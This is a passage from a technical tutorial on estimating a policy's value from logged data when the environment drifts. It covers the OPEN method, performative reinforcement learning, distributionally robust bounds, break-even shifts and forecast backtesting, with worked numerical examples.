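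The analyst therefore has to forecast the date effects, for example by matching weekdays or fitting a trend. Data from many people make the estimates of past effects less noisy. If one person's reward on one date has noise with standard deviation σ, averaging over 100 people reduces the standard error of each date effect to about σ/10. A straight line fitted to ten such effects predicts the next one with a standard error of about 0.07σ, compared with 0.68σ for one person's record. The forecast still assumes that the effects follow a straight line.

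An analyst who only wants to compare two policies may not need this forecast. If the date changes rewards by the same amount whatever the action, and does not change the observations, its effect cancels out when one policy's value is subtracted from the other's. In the two-patient example, treating everyone in any given week scores 2 points lower than treating nobody that week.

The date effect does not cancel in the drifting advertising example, where B's click rate falls and A's stays the same. Bian and colleagues describe an extension with a separate date effect for each action, but the analyst must then forecast how the gap between those effects will change. The observations can also change with the date, for instance when sicker patients arrive, and two policies may treat those patients differently.

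A new user has no records from which to estimate a person effect, so a forecast for new users requires an assumption about who will arrive, for example, that they will resemble existing users on average.

The two-way model lets actions change a person's later observations but treats the person and date effects as fixed before anyone acts. If a recommender's past choices have changed what all its users want, the estimated date effects will include this active drift and would not apply to a different policy.

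## When the policy itself changes the environment

Chandak and colleagues give a numerical example of active drift, using the robot whose motors wear out when it runs. The robot does one task a day and receives a reward of 8 if it walks and 10 if it runs, but running lowers all later returns by a small percentage.

Suppose each day of running wears the motors enough to reduce all later daily earnings by 1%, whether the robot runs or walks. A robot that always runs earns 10 on the first day and 9.90 on the second. From day 24 it earns less than the 8 a day that a robot that always walks earns, and by day 48 it has earned less in total. But on any single day, running earns 25% more than walking, however worn the motors are. A method that treats the wear as passive drift would therefore choose running every day and keep adding to the wear.

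### Why the logged trend misleads

Suppose the logging policy makes a robot walk with probability 0.9 and run with probability 0.1, and the evaluation policy reverses these probabilities. When the robot is new, the logging policy has an expected return of 8.2 a day and the evaluation policy 9.8. Expected returns fall by 0.1% a day under the logging policy, but would fall by 0.9% a day under the evaluation policy.

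After 100 logged days, the evaluation policy's value has fallen from 9.8 to about 8.9. Extending this trend for another 100 days gives a forecast of 8.0, compared with 6.7 for the logging policy, so the evaluation policy looks better. But if the operator deploys it, the faster wear it causes will bring its value down to 3.6.

The analyst needs to know how the value would change if the new policy had caused the robot's wear. Fitting a better curve to the value series would not help, because every point in the series describes a robot that the logging policy had used up to that time.

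### Assuming a fixed response

The logs contain only one history of the robot, and nobody can restart that history with a different policy. Treating it as one long episode would require the standard methods for tasks without an end, which assume that the system can return to its earlier states. A worn motor does not become new again, and Chandak points out that a patient cannot return to an earlier age.

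Chandak and colleagues instead assume that the environment may keep changing but always responds to behaviour in the same way. They also assume that the evaluation policy's current value says enough about the environment to predict its next value. If M_i is the environment in episode i, π is the evaluation policy and π′ is whichever policy runs in that episode, the assumption is

$$\Pr\bigl(J_{i+1}(\pi)=y\mid M_i=m;\pi'\bigr)=\Pr\bigl(J_{i+1}(\pi)=y\mid J_i(\pi)=j;\pi'\bigr)$$

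for every episode i and every environment m in which π has the value j. The log then contains many examples of the same kind of step, one for each pair of neighbouring episodes.

The robot satisfies this assumption. The evaluation policy's value is 9.8 times the fraction of performance that remains, so we can infer the condition of the motors from the value. Each day under the evaluation policy multiplies the expected value by 0.991, and each day under the logging policy multiplies it by 0.999. These factors stay the same as the value falls.

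The assumption fails if a motor deteriorates without affecting performance until it breaks. The policy may have a value of 8 today on two robots, one with sound motors and one with motors about to fail. Tomorrow its value will still be 8 on the first robot but 0 on the second. Looking further back would not help, because both robots may have had the same returns every day. Forecasting the condition of the motors instead could reveal the approaching breakdown, but only if the logs include a suitable sensor reading.

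In other cases a longer history is enough. Suppose a policy's value in episode i is sin(i). Two successive values determine the next one, since sin(i+1) = 2cos(1)sin(i) − sin(i−1), but a single value doesn't, because a value near zero could be about to rise or fall. Chandak and colleagues therefore let the prediction use several past values.

### Using the weights twice

The method that Chandak and colleagues built on this assumption is called OPEN, for off-policy evaluation for non-stationary domains. It has four steps:

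1. Estimate the evaluation policy's value in each logged episode with importance weights.
2. Multiply each estimate by the importance weight of the episode before it.
3. Learn from these numbers how one value leads to the next under the evaluation policy.
4. Apply this relationship repeatedly to forecast the values after deployment.

The second step corrects the wear. If Ĵ_{i+1} is the estimated value in episode i+1 and ρ_i is the weight of the whole of episode i, then

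$$E_\pi\bigl[J_{i+1}(\pi)\mid J_i(\pi)=j\bigr]=E_\beta\bigl[\rho_i\,\hat J_{i+1}(\pi)\mid M_i=m\bigr],$$

where β stands for the logging policies. Ĵ_{i+1} already corrects for the actions taken in episode i+1. The extra weight corrects for the actions in episode i, which helped to shape the environment of episode i+1. The environment responds to a given set of actions in the same way whichever policy chose them, so its probabilities cancel, as they do in ordinary importance sampling.

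In the robot example, a day of running has a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9 and a day of walking has a weight of 1/9. For a new robot, the evaluation policy's value the next day is 9.8 after walking and 9.702 after running. The plain average over the logged actions is 0.9 × 9.8 + 0.1 × 9.702 = 9.790, which is 0.1% below 9.8. With the extra weight, the average is 0.9 × (1/9) × 9.8 + 0.1 × 9 × 9.702 = 9.712, which gives the correct fall of 0.9%.

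The support condition still applies, so the logging policy must sometimes choose to run. The formula also assumes that an action directly affects the next environment. If wear from today's running appeared only after three days, the analyst would need to include weights from more episodes.

If the analyst knows that the drift is purely passive, the extra weight only adds noise. If the logs come from the evaluation policy, all the weights are 1 and the method does not need to separate active from passive drift.

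### Why noise hides the relationship

The third step is an *autoregression*, which predicts each value from earlier ones. The analyst has only noisy estimates of these values. Although noise in the value being predicted averages out with enough data, noise in the earlier values used as inputs biases the result.

Suppose the logs come from the evaluation policy itself. Its value varies around a long-run mean with a variance of 1, and on average 90% of each episode's deviation carries over to the next. Each estimate equals the true value plus independent noise with a variance of 4. Ordinary least squares divides the covariance of neighbouring estimates, 0.9, by their variance, 1 + 4 = 5, so the fitted slope is 0.18 instead of 0.9.

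More episodes would not change this. With the correct slope, about 35% of a deviation remains after ten episodes, whereas with a slope of 0.18 only 3% remains after two. If the policy's value had fallen well below its mean, the forecast would show an almost immediate recovery.

Chandak and colleagues assume in their derivation that the noise in the input is unrelated to the noise in the target, so the bias is always towards zero. This is correct in the example above, but when the logging and evaluation policies differ, the weight ρ_i affects both the input Ĵ_i and the target ρ_iĴ_{i+1}, so their errors are related. In the robot example, a line through the origin would then have a slope of about 0.970 instead of 0.991, which implies a daily decline of 3%, more than three times the true rate.

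### The previous estimate as an instrument

OPEN removes the bias with an *instrumental variable*, a standard tool in economics. A suitable instrument is correlated with the input but not with the noise in it. The previous episode's estimate, Ĵ_{i−1}, can serve as the instrument for Ĵ_i.

The method first predicts Ĵ_i from Ĵ_{i−1}, which filters out noise that is new in episode i. It then uses these predictions as the input for predicting the next value. If both relationships are straight lines through the origin, the resulting slope is

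$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_i \hat J_{i-1}\,\rho_i\hat J_{i+1}}{\sum_i \hat J_{i-1}\,\hat J_i}.$$

In the example with a true slope of 0.9, the covariance is 0.81 between estimates two episodes apart and 0.9 between neighbouring estimates. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.9, the correct slope. The noise adds nothing to either covariance because it is independent between episodes.

Under active drift, what happens in one episode affects the next, so neighbouring episodes are not independent. Chandak and colleagues prove that the previous estimate is still uncorrelated with the new noise, because the importance-weighted estimate for episode i is unbiased for that episode's environment, whatever happened earlier. The instrument, Ĵ_{i−1}, also solves the shared-weight problem because it uses the weight from a different episode.

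The drawback is a noisier slope estimate, because the formula's denominator depends on the correlation between neighbouring estimates, which is only 0.18 in the example. If all the variation is normally distributed, the covariance of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.7 with 100 episodes and 0.16 with 2,000. With 100 episodes, the denominator could easily be close to zero, and the estimated slope could be far from the truth.

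Chandak and colleagues found that the previous estimate alone was too weak an instrument in practice, so their implementation uses the unweighted return and a more stable weighted estimate from each of many past episodes. The unweighted return can help because events that change the logging policy's value often change the evaluation policy's value too.

### Weighting the errors

Using weights from two episodes makes the targets extremely variable. If the new robot runs two days in a row, the second return is 9.9, the combined weight is 81 and the target is about 802. If it walks on both days, the target is about 0.1. The average over all cases is still 9.712, but the standard deviation is about 80.

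To learn how the new policy affects wear, the analyst must distinguish this average from the 9.790 expected under the logging policy. Even with many identical new robots, the analyst would need about a million pairs of days to bring the standard error down to the size of this difference.

OPEN therefore weights the squared errors of the regression instead of the returns, as the second version of Prognosticator does. Two days of running then count 81 times as much as a pair with a weight of 1, but the target remains 9.9. Estimating the average return this way in the example reduces the effective standard deviation from 80 to 1.6, so about 430 pairs are enough for the same standard error. The improvement would be smaller on real data, because only the choice of action makes the returns in this example random.

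Long episodes remain difficult because the next environment may depend on every action in the previous episode, so the extra weight must include the ratios for every step of that episode. With twenty steps per episode, a single target may involve forty ratios.

Errors in the slope also compound over the forecast. If the estimated daily factor is 0.981 instead of 0.991, the forecast for day 100 is 15% of the starting value instead of 40%.

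### Four simulations

Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN in four simulated environments, with results that also appear in Chandak's 2022 thesis.

| Simulation | What changes | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Walking and running robot | Running lowers later returns | Active |
| Mountain car | Acceleration weakens more after faster episodes | Active |
| Type 1 diabetes | The patient's body moves between two sets of characteristics | Passive |
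| Air ambulances | The rate of urgent calls varies, and ambulances slow down with use | Hybrid |

In the last simulation, four air ambulances served 34 zones in a conflict region. A policy chose which ambulance to send to each call and when to hold one back in case a more urgent call came in.

For the robot, the logging policy mostly walked and the evaluation policy mostly ran. In the other simulations, the evaluation policy was close to the best one for the environment before it drifted, and the logging policy mixed the evaluation policy equally with random actions. Each method received 2,000 logged episodes and predicted the evaluation policy's returns over the next 200. To find the true returns, the researchers copied the environment at the end of the logs, simulated 30 futures under the evaluation policy, and averaged the returns.

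The experiments compared OPEN with three other methods: weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the importance weights; the same estimator using only the latest 400 episodes; and the weighted version of Prognosticator, which fits the trend as a sum of waves. Each method had 30 trials at each speed of drift.

Importance sampling over the whole log worked well without drift, but its bias grew as the drift sped up. Prognosticator tracked the drift better, and OPEN was often more accurate than either. But when the drift was fast, OPEN's estimates sometimes varied so much that its mean squared error rose. The researchers report these errors in plots, not as numbers.

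OPEN also did better than Prognosticator in the diabetes simulation, where the drift was passive and the extra weight was unnecessary. Chandak and colleagues attribute this to Prognosticator's sensitivity to the number of waves. With too few, it missed the trend, and with too many, it fitted noise and extrapolated badly. In further tests with passive drift, OPEN was consistently better than Prognosticator and importance sampling, except when nothing changed. In that case, importance sampling was the most accurate.

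### A consistent estimate without an interval

Chandak and colleagues prove that OPEN's slope approaches the true slope as the log grows, if the relationships are linear and the assumptions hold. The proof covers predictions from one past value, but the experiments used 400. It gives no bound on the error after 2,000 episodes.

The proof also assumes that the values remain informative as the log grows. The wearing robot does not meet this condition, because its value shrinks towards zero. Days after the first 1,000 contribute only about 14% of the expected total in the sums that determine the slope, however long the log continues, so the estimated slope does not converge to the true slope.

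OPEN gives no confidence interval, and the OPEN paper says that using the method as it stands in safety-critical settings would be "irresponsible". The paper describes a difficult choice between older methods whose intervals assume stationarity and a method that allows for active drift but gives only a single number. An interval from a method such as SPIN, which allows for passive drift, would not solve the problem, because in the robot example it would be centred on a trend that ends when the new policy starts.

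### When the environment responds to the policy

Newer research often calls this kind of feedback *performative*, because deploying a policy changes the conditions that determine how well it works. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced a model in which each policy produces its own rewards and transition probabilities. Someone deploying a policy needs to know its performative value, which *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines as the policy's value in the environment it produces.

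Suppose a site shows either advertisement A or advertisement B on each visit. A always has a click rate of 0.1. Visitors grow tired of B, so its click rate is 0.4 − 0.4p, where p is the share of visits in which the site shows it. The logging policy shows B in 20% of visits, so the logs give a click rate of 0.32 for B. Ordinary importance sampling estimates that a policy showing B in 80% of visits is worth 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.276. After visitors respond to the new policy, B's rate is only 0.08 and the policy is worth 0.084, which is less than the logging policy's 0.144.

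An analyst who knows how visitors respond can correct the estimate without new data. Increasing B's share by 0.6 lowers its click rate by 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, from 0.32 to 0.08. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) similarly proves that if deploying a prediction model shifts the outcomes in a known linear way, data from before deployment are enough for an unbiased estimate of the model's error afterwards.

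But the coefficient of 0.4 cannot be estimated from logs in which B's share is always 20%. OPEN can learn how running causes wear because the robot sometimes runs and the next day's returns show the effect. Here visitors respond to the site's overall policy, so 10,000 visits under one policy show only the response to that policy. To estimate the coefficient from data, the site would have to vary B's share.

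Some performative methods look for a *stable* policy, which is the best choice in the environment it produces. In the example, this is the policy that shows B in 75% of visits. Both advertisements then have a click rate of 0.1, so no other policy would do better if click rates stayed the same. But the stable policy is worth only 0.1, while showing B in 37.5% of visits is worth about 0.156. A policy's stability therefore does not show that it is a good one to deploy. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a similar problem with forecasts that influence events. Such a forecast can match the outcome perfectly and still have an arbitrarily bad score.

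Stability can also be hard to reach. If the site repeatedly switched to whichever advertisement had the higher click rate, it would alternate between showing only A and showing only B. The 2022 paper proves that repeated retraining converges if the environment responds smoothly and the retraining includes a term that discourages extreme policies.

*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) removes the smoothness assumption by letting the learner choose at random among several policies at the start of each episode. After T rounds of learning, small changes to these policies could appear to gain at most an amount proportional to 1/√T, even if the environment responds abruptly.

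Ruling out better policies of any kind is harder. Mandal gives an example in which every random mixture leaves a gap that never disappears. The paper's positive result assumes that transition probabilities differ by at most ε_P between the environments that policies produce. Under this assumption, the method reaches a gap of order γε_P/(1−γ)³, where γ is the discount factor. No method that learns from sampled episodes can guarantee a gap below order γε_P/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, the two expressions differ by a factor of 10,000, so the best achievable gap remains uncertain.

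These guarantees require deploying many policies and observing how the environment responds to each. They also concern an alternative policy's value in the environments that the deployed policies produced, not in the one it would produce itself. They therefore do not replace an estimate of a new policy's value from old logs.

Most performative models assume that the environment responds fully and immediately to each new policy, but the robot responds gradually as wear accumulates. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) extends the theory to gradual responses, which brings it closer to the problem that OPEN addresses. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) prove a central limit theorem for models whose predictions affect their targets. The theorem gives confidence intervals for the model's parameters, but not for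 the future value of an undeployed policy.

### Measuring both causes of drift

*Learning under Distributional Drift* (Zaichyk, 2025) measures passive and active drift on the same scale, Fisher–Rao distance, which is larger when two nearby distributions are easier to tell apart from data. At each step, passive drift is how far the environment would have moved without the learner's action, and active drift is the additional movement the action caused. The drift budget C_T is the sum of both over T steps, with active drift multiplied by a constant.

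The theory compares a learner's average recorded loss with its average expected loss one step later, after the environment has moved. Under smoothness conditions, the expected gap is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+\frac{C_T}{T}.$$

The first term comes from sampling noise and the second from the average drift per step. Zaichyk also proves that some environments produce a gap of this order, so a better analysis could improve only the constants. If the drift averages 0.01 per step and we ignore the constants, the two terms are equal after 10,000 steps. After that, drift accounts for most of the gap and more data helps little.

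The learner may not be able to detect this drift from its recorded losses. In the proof, the environment repeatedly moves a small distance δ in one of two directions and then returns. Each movement changes the next step's expected loss in proportion to δ, but gives evidence about its direction only in proportion to δ². Many small movements can therefore add up to a substantial effect while the logs fit different paths almost equally well.

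Other measurements can be more informative than the losses. In an experiment with regional sales data and simulated feedback, a monitor that tracked only the model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.27 with step-to-step changes in expected loss. Monitors that also tracked order quantities and other sales details reached 0.62 to 0.64. Tracking every available variable was not always best, because some added noise.

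Zaichyk's bound applies only to the average gap one step ahead, for a learner that is already running. An analyst with old logs would still need to know how the environment will respond to a different policy.

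## Reporting how much change a bound can withstand

An analyst can bound a policy's future value by assuming only a limit on how far the environment will move, without predicting the direction as a trend forecast requires. The analyst defines a set of possible future environments within that limit and calculates the policy's value in the worst of them. If the real future environment is in the set, the policy will be worth at least that much. The analyst can also work backwards from a decision to find how large a change would overturn it.

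### The worst environment within a given distance

Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, developed this approach for problems with a single decision per visit. They measure the distance between environments by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If a click rate changes from p to q, the divergence is

$$D=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

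The divergence is measured in nats. It is zero if nothing changes, and for small changes it grows with the square of the change. The set contains every environment whose divergence from the logged one is at most δ, the *radius*. Within this limit, both the mix of visitors and their responses can change in any way.

Searching through all these environments directly would be impossible, but an equivalent *dual formula* needs only a search over one positive number, α:

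$$V_\delta=\max_{\alpha>0}\bigl[-\alpha\ln W(\alpha)-\alpha\delta\bigr],\qquad W(\alpha)=E\bigl[e^{-R/\alpha}\bigr].$$

Here V_δ is the policy's value in the worst environment, and R is the reward it would earn in the logged environment. The symbols α and δ are not error probabilities here. In an environment with divergence D, the policy's value is at least −α ln W(α) − αD for every positive α, and the α that maximizes this bound gives the exact worst case.

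In the worst environment, the probability of each outcome is its old probability times e^(−R/α), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. This makes good outcomes rarer and bad ones more common. For a click rate of 0.30 and a radius of 0.0062, the best α is about 4. A click then becomes 17% less likely and a visit without a click 7% more likely, so the click rate falls to 0.25.

| Radius δ (nats) | Worst-case click rate |
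|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.001 | 0.28 |
| 0.0062 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.36 or more | 0 |

For a small radius δ, the worst-case value is roughly the mean reward minus √(2δ) times the reward's standard deviation. Noisy rewards therefore make a policy look fragile, even if the noise is unrelated to drift. A policy that earned exactly 0.30 on every visit would look immune to any change, because the KL divergence is infinite for outcomes that were impossible in the logged environment, and the set excludes them however large the radius.

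### Estimating the worst case from logs

W(α) is an average, so the analyst can estimate it with importance weights, but needs to divide the weights by their sum. Otherwise, an average weight below e^(−δ) makes the formula grow without limit as α increases. With a radius δ of 0.0062, an average weight of 0.993 is low enough to cause this. In the first section's advertising example, this would happen in about a third of logs with 10,000 visits.

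Kallus, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, added a reward model. The two kinds of robustness in the title are different: "doubly robust" refers to errors in the estimated models, and "distributionally robust" to changes in the environment. The obvious approach would need a separate model of e^(−R/α) for every possible α. Kallus and colleagues avoid this as follows:

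1. Use part of the data to get a rough estimate of the best α.
2. Use another part to fit models that predict e^(−R/α) and Re^(−R/α) at that α. If the logging probabilities are unknown, fit a model for them too.
3. On the remaining data, correct the predictions with importance weights, as in an ordinary doubly robust estimate.
4. Use the two corrected averages to solve for the best α again, and calculate the worst-case value.

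The procedure then repeats with the parts of the data swapped. Kallus and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the estimate is approximately normal and has the smallest possible variance. Errors in the models affect the estimate only through their product, so a good model of the logging probabilities can make up for a reward model that improves slowly as data are added. An analyst can then calculate an ordinary confidence interval for the worst-case value at a given radius.

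In simulations from 2022 with radii from 0.1 to 0.3, the method was more accurate than weighting alone once the logs were large enough. It could be less stable when the logs were small, the radius was large and the logging probabilities were unknown.

These theorems assume that all logged visits come from the same environment. If the environment drifted during the logs, the set surrounds an average of past environments, and its radius must also cover the distance from that average to the present environment. Using only recent logs reduces this distance.

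### Finding the break-even shift

Choosing a radius in advance is difficult, but a decision often supplies a threshold. Suppose a policy has an estimated click rate of 0.30 and is worth deploying only if the rate exceeds 0.25. The divergence between these rates is

$$0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.30}+0.75\ln\frac{0.75}{0.70}\approx0.0062.$$

Before allowing for sampling error, the decision is therefore right under any shift in the click distribution with a divergence below about 0.0062 nats, the *break-even shift*. This threshold is also safe for any other reward between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.30, because a given divergence can change the mean most when every reward is either 0 or 1.

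To include sampling error, the analyst replaces the estimate with its lower confidence bound. If the 95% lower bound is 0.28, the break-even shift falls from 0.0062 to 0.0023. With weighted clicks between 0 and 4, getting a bound this close to the estimate from Hoeffding's inequality takes about 60,000 visits. If the lower bound is 0.25 or less, the decision has no margin for drift.

For other rewards, the analyst can calculate a lower confidence bound on the worst-case value at increasing radii and stop when the bound falls to the threshold. Trying many radii does not require a correction for multiple tests, because the reported radius can be too large only if the bound fails at the true break-even radius.

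The same approach can compare two policies. In the advertising example, A has a click rate of 0.1 and B has 0.3, so the policy that mostly shows B is better as long as B's rate stays higher. If a visitor's responses to the two advertisements are independent, the smallest shift that makes the rates equal has a divergence of 0.067 and brings both to about 0.18. In the drifting version of the example, B's click rate averaged 0.425 in the first half of the logs and 0.175 in the second. This shift alone has a divergence of 0.14, about twice what is needed to make the rates equal. An analyst who compared the two divergences would have had reason not to rely on the average.

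### Comparing it with past shifts

A figure such as 0.0023 is hard to interpret without comparing it to past changes. Suppose the evaluation policy's estimated click rates over the last five months were 0.33, 0.31, 0.32, 0.29 and 0.30. The largest shift between consecutive months, from 0.32 to 0.29, has a divergence of 0.0021. This is slightly below 0.0023, so the decision would barely hold if next month's change were as large.

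The comparison should cover the same length of time as the forecast. The largest shift over three months is from 0.33 to 0.29, with a divergence of 0.0037. Judging by this record, the margin of 0.0023 is too small for a forecast three months ahead. Divergences from successive months can't be added together, because doubling a fall from 0.30 to 0.27 raises its divergence from 0.0022 to 0.0089.

Sampling noise makes past shifts look larger than they were. With 1,000 unweighted visits a month, the measured divergence between two months with the same true click rate would average about 0.001, and importance weights would usually increase it.

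Past shifts are evidence about future ones, but a larger change could still occur after the logs end. Even if next month's shift came from the same distribution as the four past ones, it would have a one in five chance of exceeding them all.

The analyst must also measure past shifts and the break-even shift on the same distribution. Blanchet and colleagues estimated a radius from records of 180,002 Michigan voters in the 2006 primary election. They repeatedly compared voters in a random fifth of the cities with those in the rest, and about 90% of the divergences were below 0.2. That value is more than thirty times the break-even figure of 0.0062, but the divergences include differences in voters' characteristics as well as in their responses.

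Such differences may hardly affect a policy's value. Suppose the share of a site's visitors who use phones rises from 50% to 60%, and that phone users click at a rate of 0.29 and others at 0.31. The change in the mix has a divergence of 0.020. A shift of that size could lower the click rate from 0.30 to 0.21 in the worst case, but this one lowers it only to 0.298. The shift to compare with 0.0062 is the one in the click distribution itself, which is tiny.

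### Bounding every part of the return distribution

A hospital may care about its worst outcomes as well as the average. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) bounds the whole distribution of returns. To estimate the probability that the return is at most x, for any level x, it adds up the importance weights of the logged episodes whose return is at most x and divides by the total number of logged episodes.

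They calculate confidence intervals for this probability at several values of x and divide the total error probability among the intervals. Because the probability can only rise as x increases, these intervals also bound it at every value in between. Together they form a band that contains the whole curve with, say, 95% probability at any sample size. Bounds on the mean, the median and other summaries follow from the band and all hold at once.

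To allow for a shift, the analyst assumes the curve moves up or down by at most ε at any level. The largest such move is the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance*. Widening the band by ε on each side and cutting it off at 0 and 1 keeps the guarantee for the new environment. For a click, the distance is the change in the click rate, so a lower bound of 0.28 and a threshold of 0.25 give a break-even ε of 0.03.

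The same shift can affect some summaries much more than others. Suppose returns are evenly spread between 0 and 100 and we know their distribution exactly. With ε = 0.05, the median could fall from 50 to 45 and the mean from 50 to 45.1. The average of the worst 5% of returns could fall from 2.5 to 0, because a shift of this size could turn all of those returns into 0. Unlike a KL set, this set allows outcomes that have never occurred, provided they lie within the known range.

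Chandak and colleagues also offer a version that assumes a smooth trend at each level and, like SPIN, uses the wild bootstrap. Its coverage is only approximate. Both versions need the logging probabilities, and their estimates can become extremely noisy for long episodes.

### When the environment can drift at every step

The environment can change during a long sequence of decisions. *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) assumes that rewards and transition probabilities change by at most a fixed amount per step. It measures changes in transitions by the *Wasserstein distance*, which depends on how much probability moves and how far. Unlike the KL divergence, this distance stays finite when a previously impossible outcome becomes possible.

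The planner is given the current environment but not how it will change, so it plans for the most harmful change allowed. At t steps ahead, it lowers each reward by t times the limit on reward change per step and moves as much probability as allowed to the worst next state. It then works backward from the final step to compute each action's worst-case value.

The loss grows quickly with the planning horizon. Suppose a policy earns 1 per step at first, and the reward can fall by another 0.001 at each step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the worst case lowers the discounted total from 10 to 9.91, a loss of 0.9%. With γ = 0.99, it lowers the total from 100 to 90.1, a loss of 9.9%.

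Lecarpentier and Rachelson also state a limit on how much a policy's value can differ between the environments at two times. The limit is the number of steps between those times, multiplied by the limit on the change in expected reward per step, divided by 1−γ. This is correct if only rewards drift, but it can be far too small if transitions drift. In the two-state chain from the section on unrestricted futures, with the states two units apart, giving the chain a 0.00005 probability of leaving the good state lowers its value by 0.985, while the stated limit is 0.01.

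Their 2019 experiment did not need this limit because the planner could search to the end. A simulated traveller chose between a nearer goal on the right and a farther one on the left, and the way to one or both goals became slippery over time. The cautious planner always went left. Compared with a planner that ignored drift, it did better when the right side became slippery and worse when the left side did, but its results varied less.

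This kind of search takes a lot of computation. With 20 states and 4 actions, a tree six steps deep can have 80^6 end points, or about 260 billion. The search also needs an accurate model of the current environment, which an analyst would have to estimate from logs. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-based S-rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, for one type of KL set, a number of simulator samples proportional to 1/(1−γ)^4 is enough to estimate robust values to a given accuracy. Going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies this number by 10,000. Logs are also less convenient than a simulator, which can produce any transition on request.

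### A 2026 bound without stationarity

*Adaptive Estimation and Optimal Control in Offline Contextual MDPs without Stationarity* (Bhattacharyya, Chakrabarty and Banerjee, 2026) uses logs to estimate how states change. The model includes a recorded *context*, such as a patient's changing biological markers. The contexts and states may drift while the logs are being collected, but the transition probabilities for a given state, action and context must stay the same. The method can therefore handle drift that the recorded context explains, but not an unrecorded change such as a new strain of a disease.

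Their evaluation bound multiplies the error in the estimated transitions by the largest reward and by

$$\frac{2\sqrt2\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This factor is about 255 for γ = 0.9 and 28,000 for γ = 0.99. The paper measures the error by the square of the *Hellinger distance*, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. The square appears to be a mistake, because the proof in the appendix bounds the square of the value error and then treats the result as a bound on the value error itself.

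The printed formula fails in a simple example. Suppose there are two states, one earning +1 and the other −1, both equally likely at every step, and the estimated model gives the +1 state a probability of 0.501. With γ = 0.9, the estimated value is off by 0.018, but the formula allows an error of only 0.00013. A standard argument gives a bound with the same factor but the unsquared Hellinger distance, which allows an error of 0.18.

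With this correction, the bound is very loose. In the paper's simulations with 1,000 observations, the best estimates had an average squared distance of about 0.005, so the distance was about 0.07. For γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound would then be about 18, while the largest possible error is 20.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also cover an environment that changes after the logs end. They add terms for the change in the transition probabilities and in the long-run mix of states, and multiply these by the same factor. The analyst must supply the size of both changes. The result bounds the expected error but gives no confidence interval, and it assumes that future contexts have the same distribution as the logged ones.

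### Choosing a radius or a trend

Many worst-case bounds are too loose to support a decision. A radius of 0.2 may be a reasonable estimate of the differences between cities, but it gives a click rate of 0.30 a worst-case bound of 0.05. Blanchet and colleagues warn that too large a radius produces policies that always choose the action with the least variable reward. They call the choice of radius "more a managerial decision" than a scientific procedure, and suggest accepting the largest radius whose loss in expected value fits the budget, much like an insurance premium.

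A large radius can still help in choosing a policy. One study of Michigan voters tested policies for sending out letters that encouraged people to vote. Each of 101 cities was left out of the training data in turn and used for testing. The reward was 1 for a vote and 0 otherwise, minus the cost of the letter. Policies learned with a radius of 0.2 had an average reward similar to that of ordinary policies but did better in the worst cities, with a 5th percentile of −0.079 instead of −0.110.

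The main argument for reporting a radius is that it makes the assumption visible. A manager who reads that a decision holds up to 0.0023 nats, and that the largest shift over three months was 0.0037, can see why the analyst advises against deployment. For a single click rate, saying that the rate can fall from 0.28 to 0.25 without changing the decision is even clearer. Divergence is more useful when the rewards are more complicated or the evidence about past shifts comes from other products or cities. The assumption can still be wrong, though, and an easily understood radius does not make a loose bound more informative.

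A forecast that assumes a trend becomes more precise with more data if the chosen shape is right, but a reader may not notice how much the result depends on that shape. A radius limits the size of the change without assuming its shape or direction, but more data cannot remove the allowance for change.

An analyst can combine them by centering the set on a trend forecast. In the drifting advertising example, the new policy averaged 0.26 clicks per visit and will be worth 0.04 in the next block of 1,000 visits if the decline continues. A set centered on the average needs a radius of about 0.17 to include that value. A set centered on the straight-line forecast of 0.04 already includes it, and a radius of 0.005 also covers the case where the decline stops at 0.06.

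## Testing the forecast, deciding and monitoring

An analyst can test a forecasting method on past data before relying on it for a launch. In a *rolling backtest*, the analyst hides the latest part of the logs, forecasts the hidden periods from the earlier ones, and checks whether the forecast intervals contain the actual results. The analyst then moves the cut-off forward and repeats the test. The software in *conformalForecast* (2026) can use either all the data before each cut-off or only a fixed number of recent periods.

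The checks should use the same forecast horizon as the decision. In *An Interpretable Low-Rank State-Space Model for Multi-Horizon Simulation* (2026), one model's 90% intervals for regional temperatures covered 93% of outcomes one day ahead but only 87% at 120 days. A test at short horizons would not have revealed that coverage fell below 90%.

Each forecast may use only what the analyst would have known at the cut-off. If a visit in February leads to a purchase in March, a forecast made at the end of February must leave the purchase out. Reward models and calendar features must also use only information available at the cut-off.

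Very wide intervals can have high coverage without being useful, so it helps to score width and misses together. The *interval score* is the interval's width plus a penalty for any miss. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance by which the interval missed, so an interval of width 0.10 that misses by 0.01 scores 0.50. Lower scores are better. El Halabi and Brandt (2026) use this score as their main measure in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*. *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (2026) reports that setting the width from recent forecast errors instead of all past ones improved the score by 13–15% at horizons of 1, 5 and 22 steps.

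### Noisy targets and overlapping forecasts

In off-policy evaluation, even the hidden periods give only another importance-weighted estimate of the new policy's true value, so a valid interval can contain the true value but miss that estimate.

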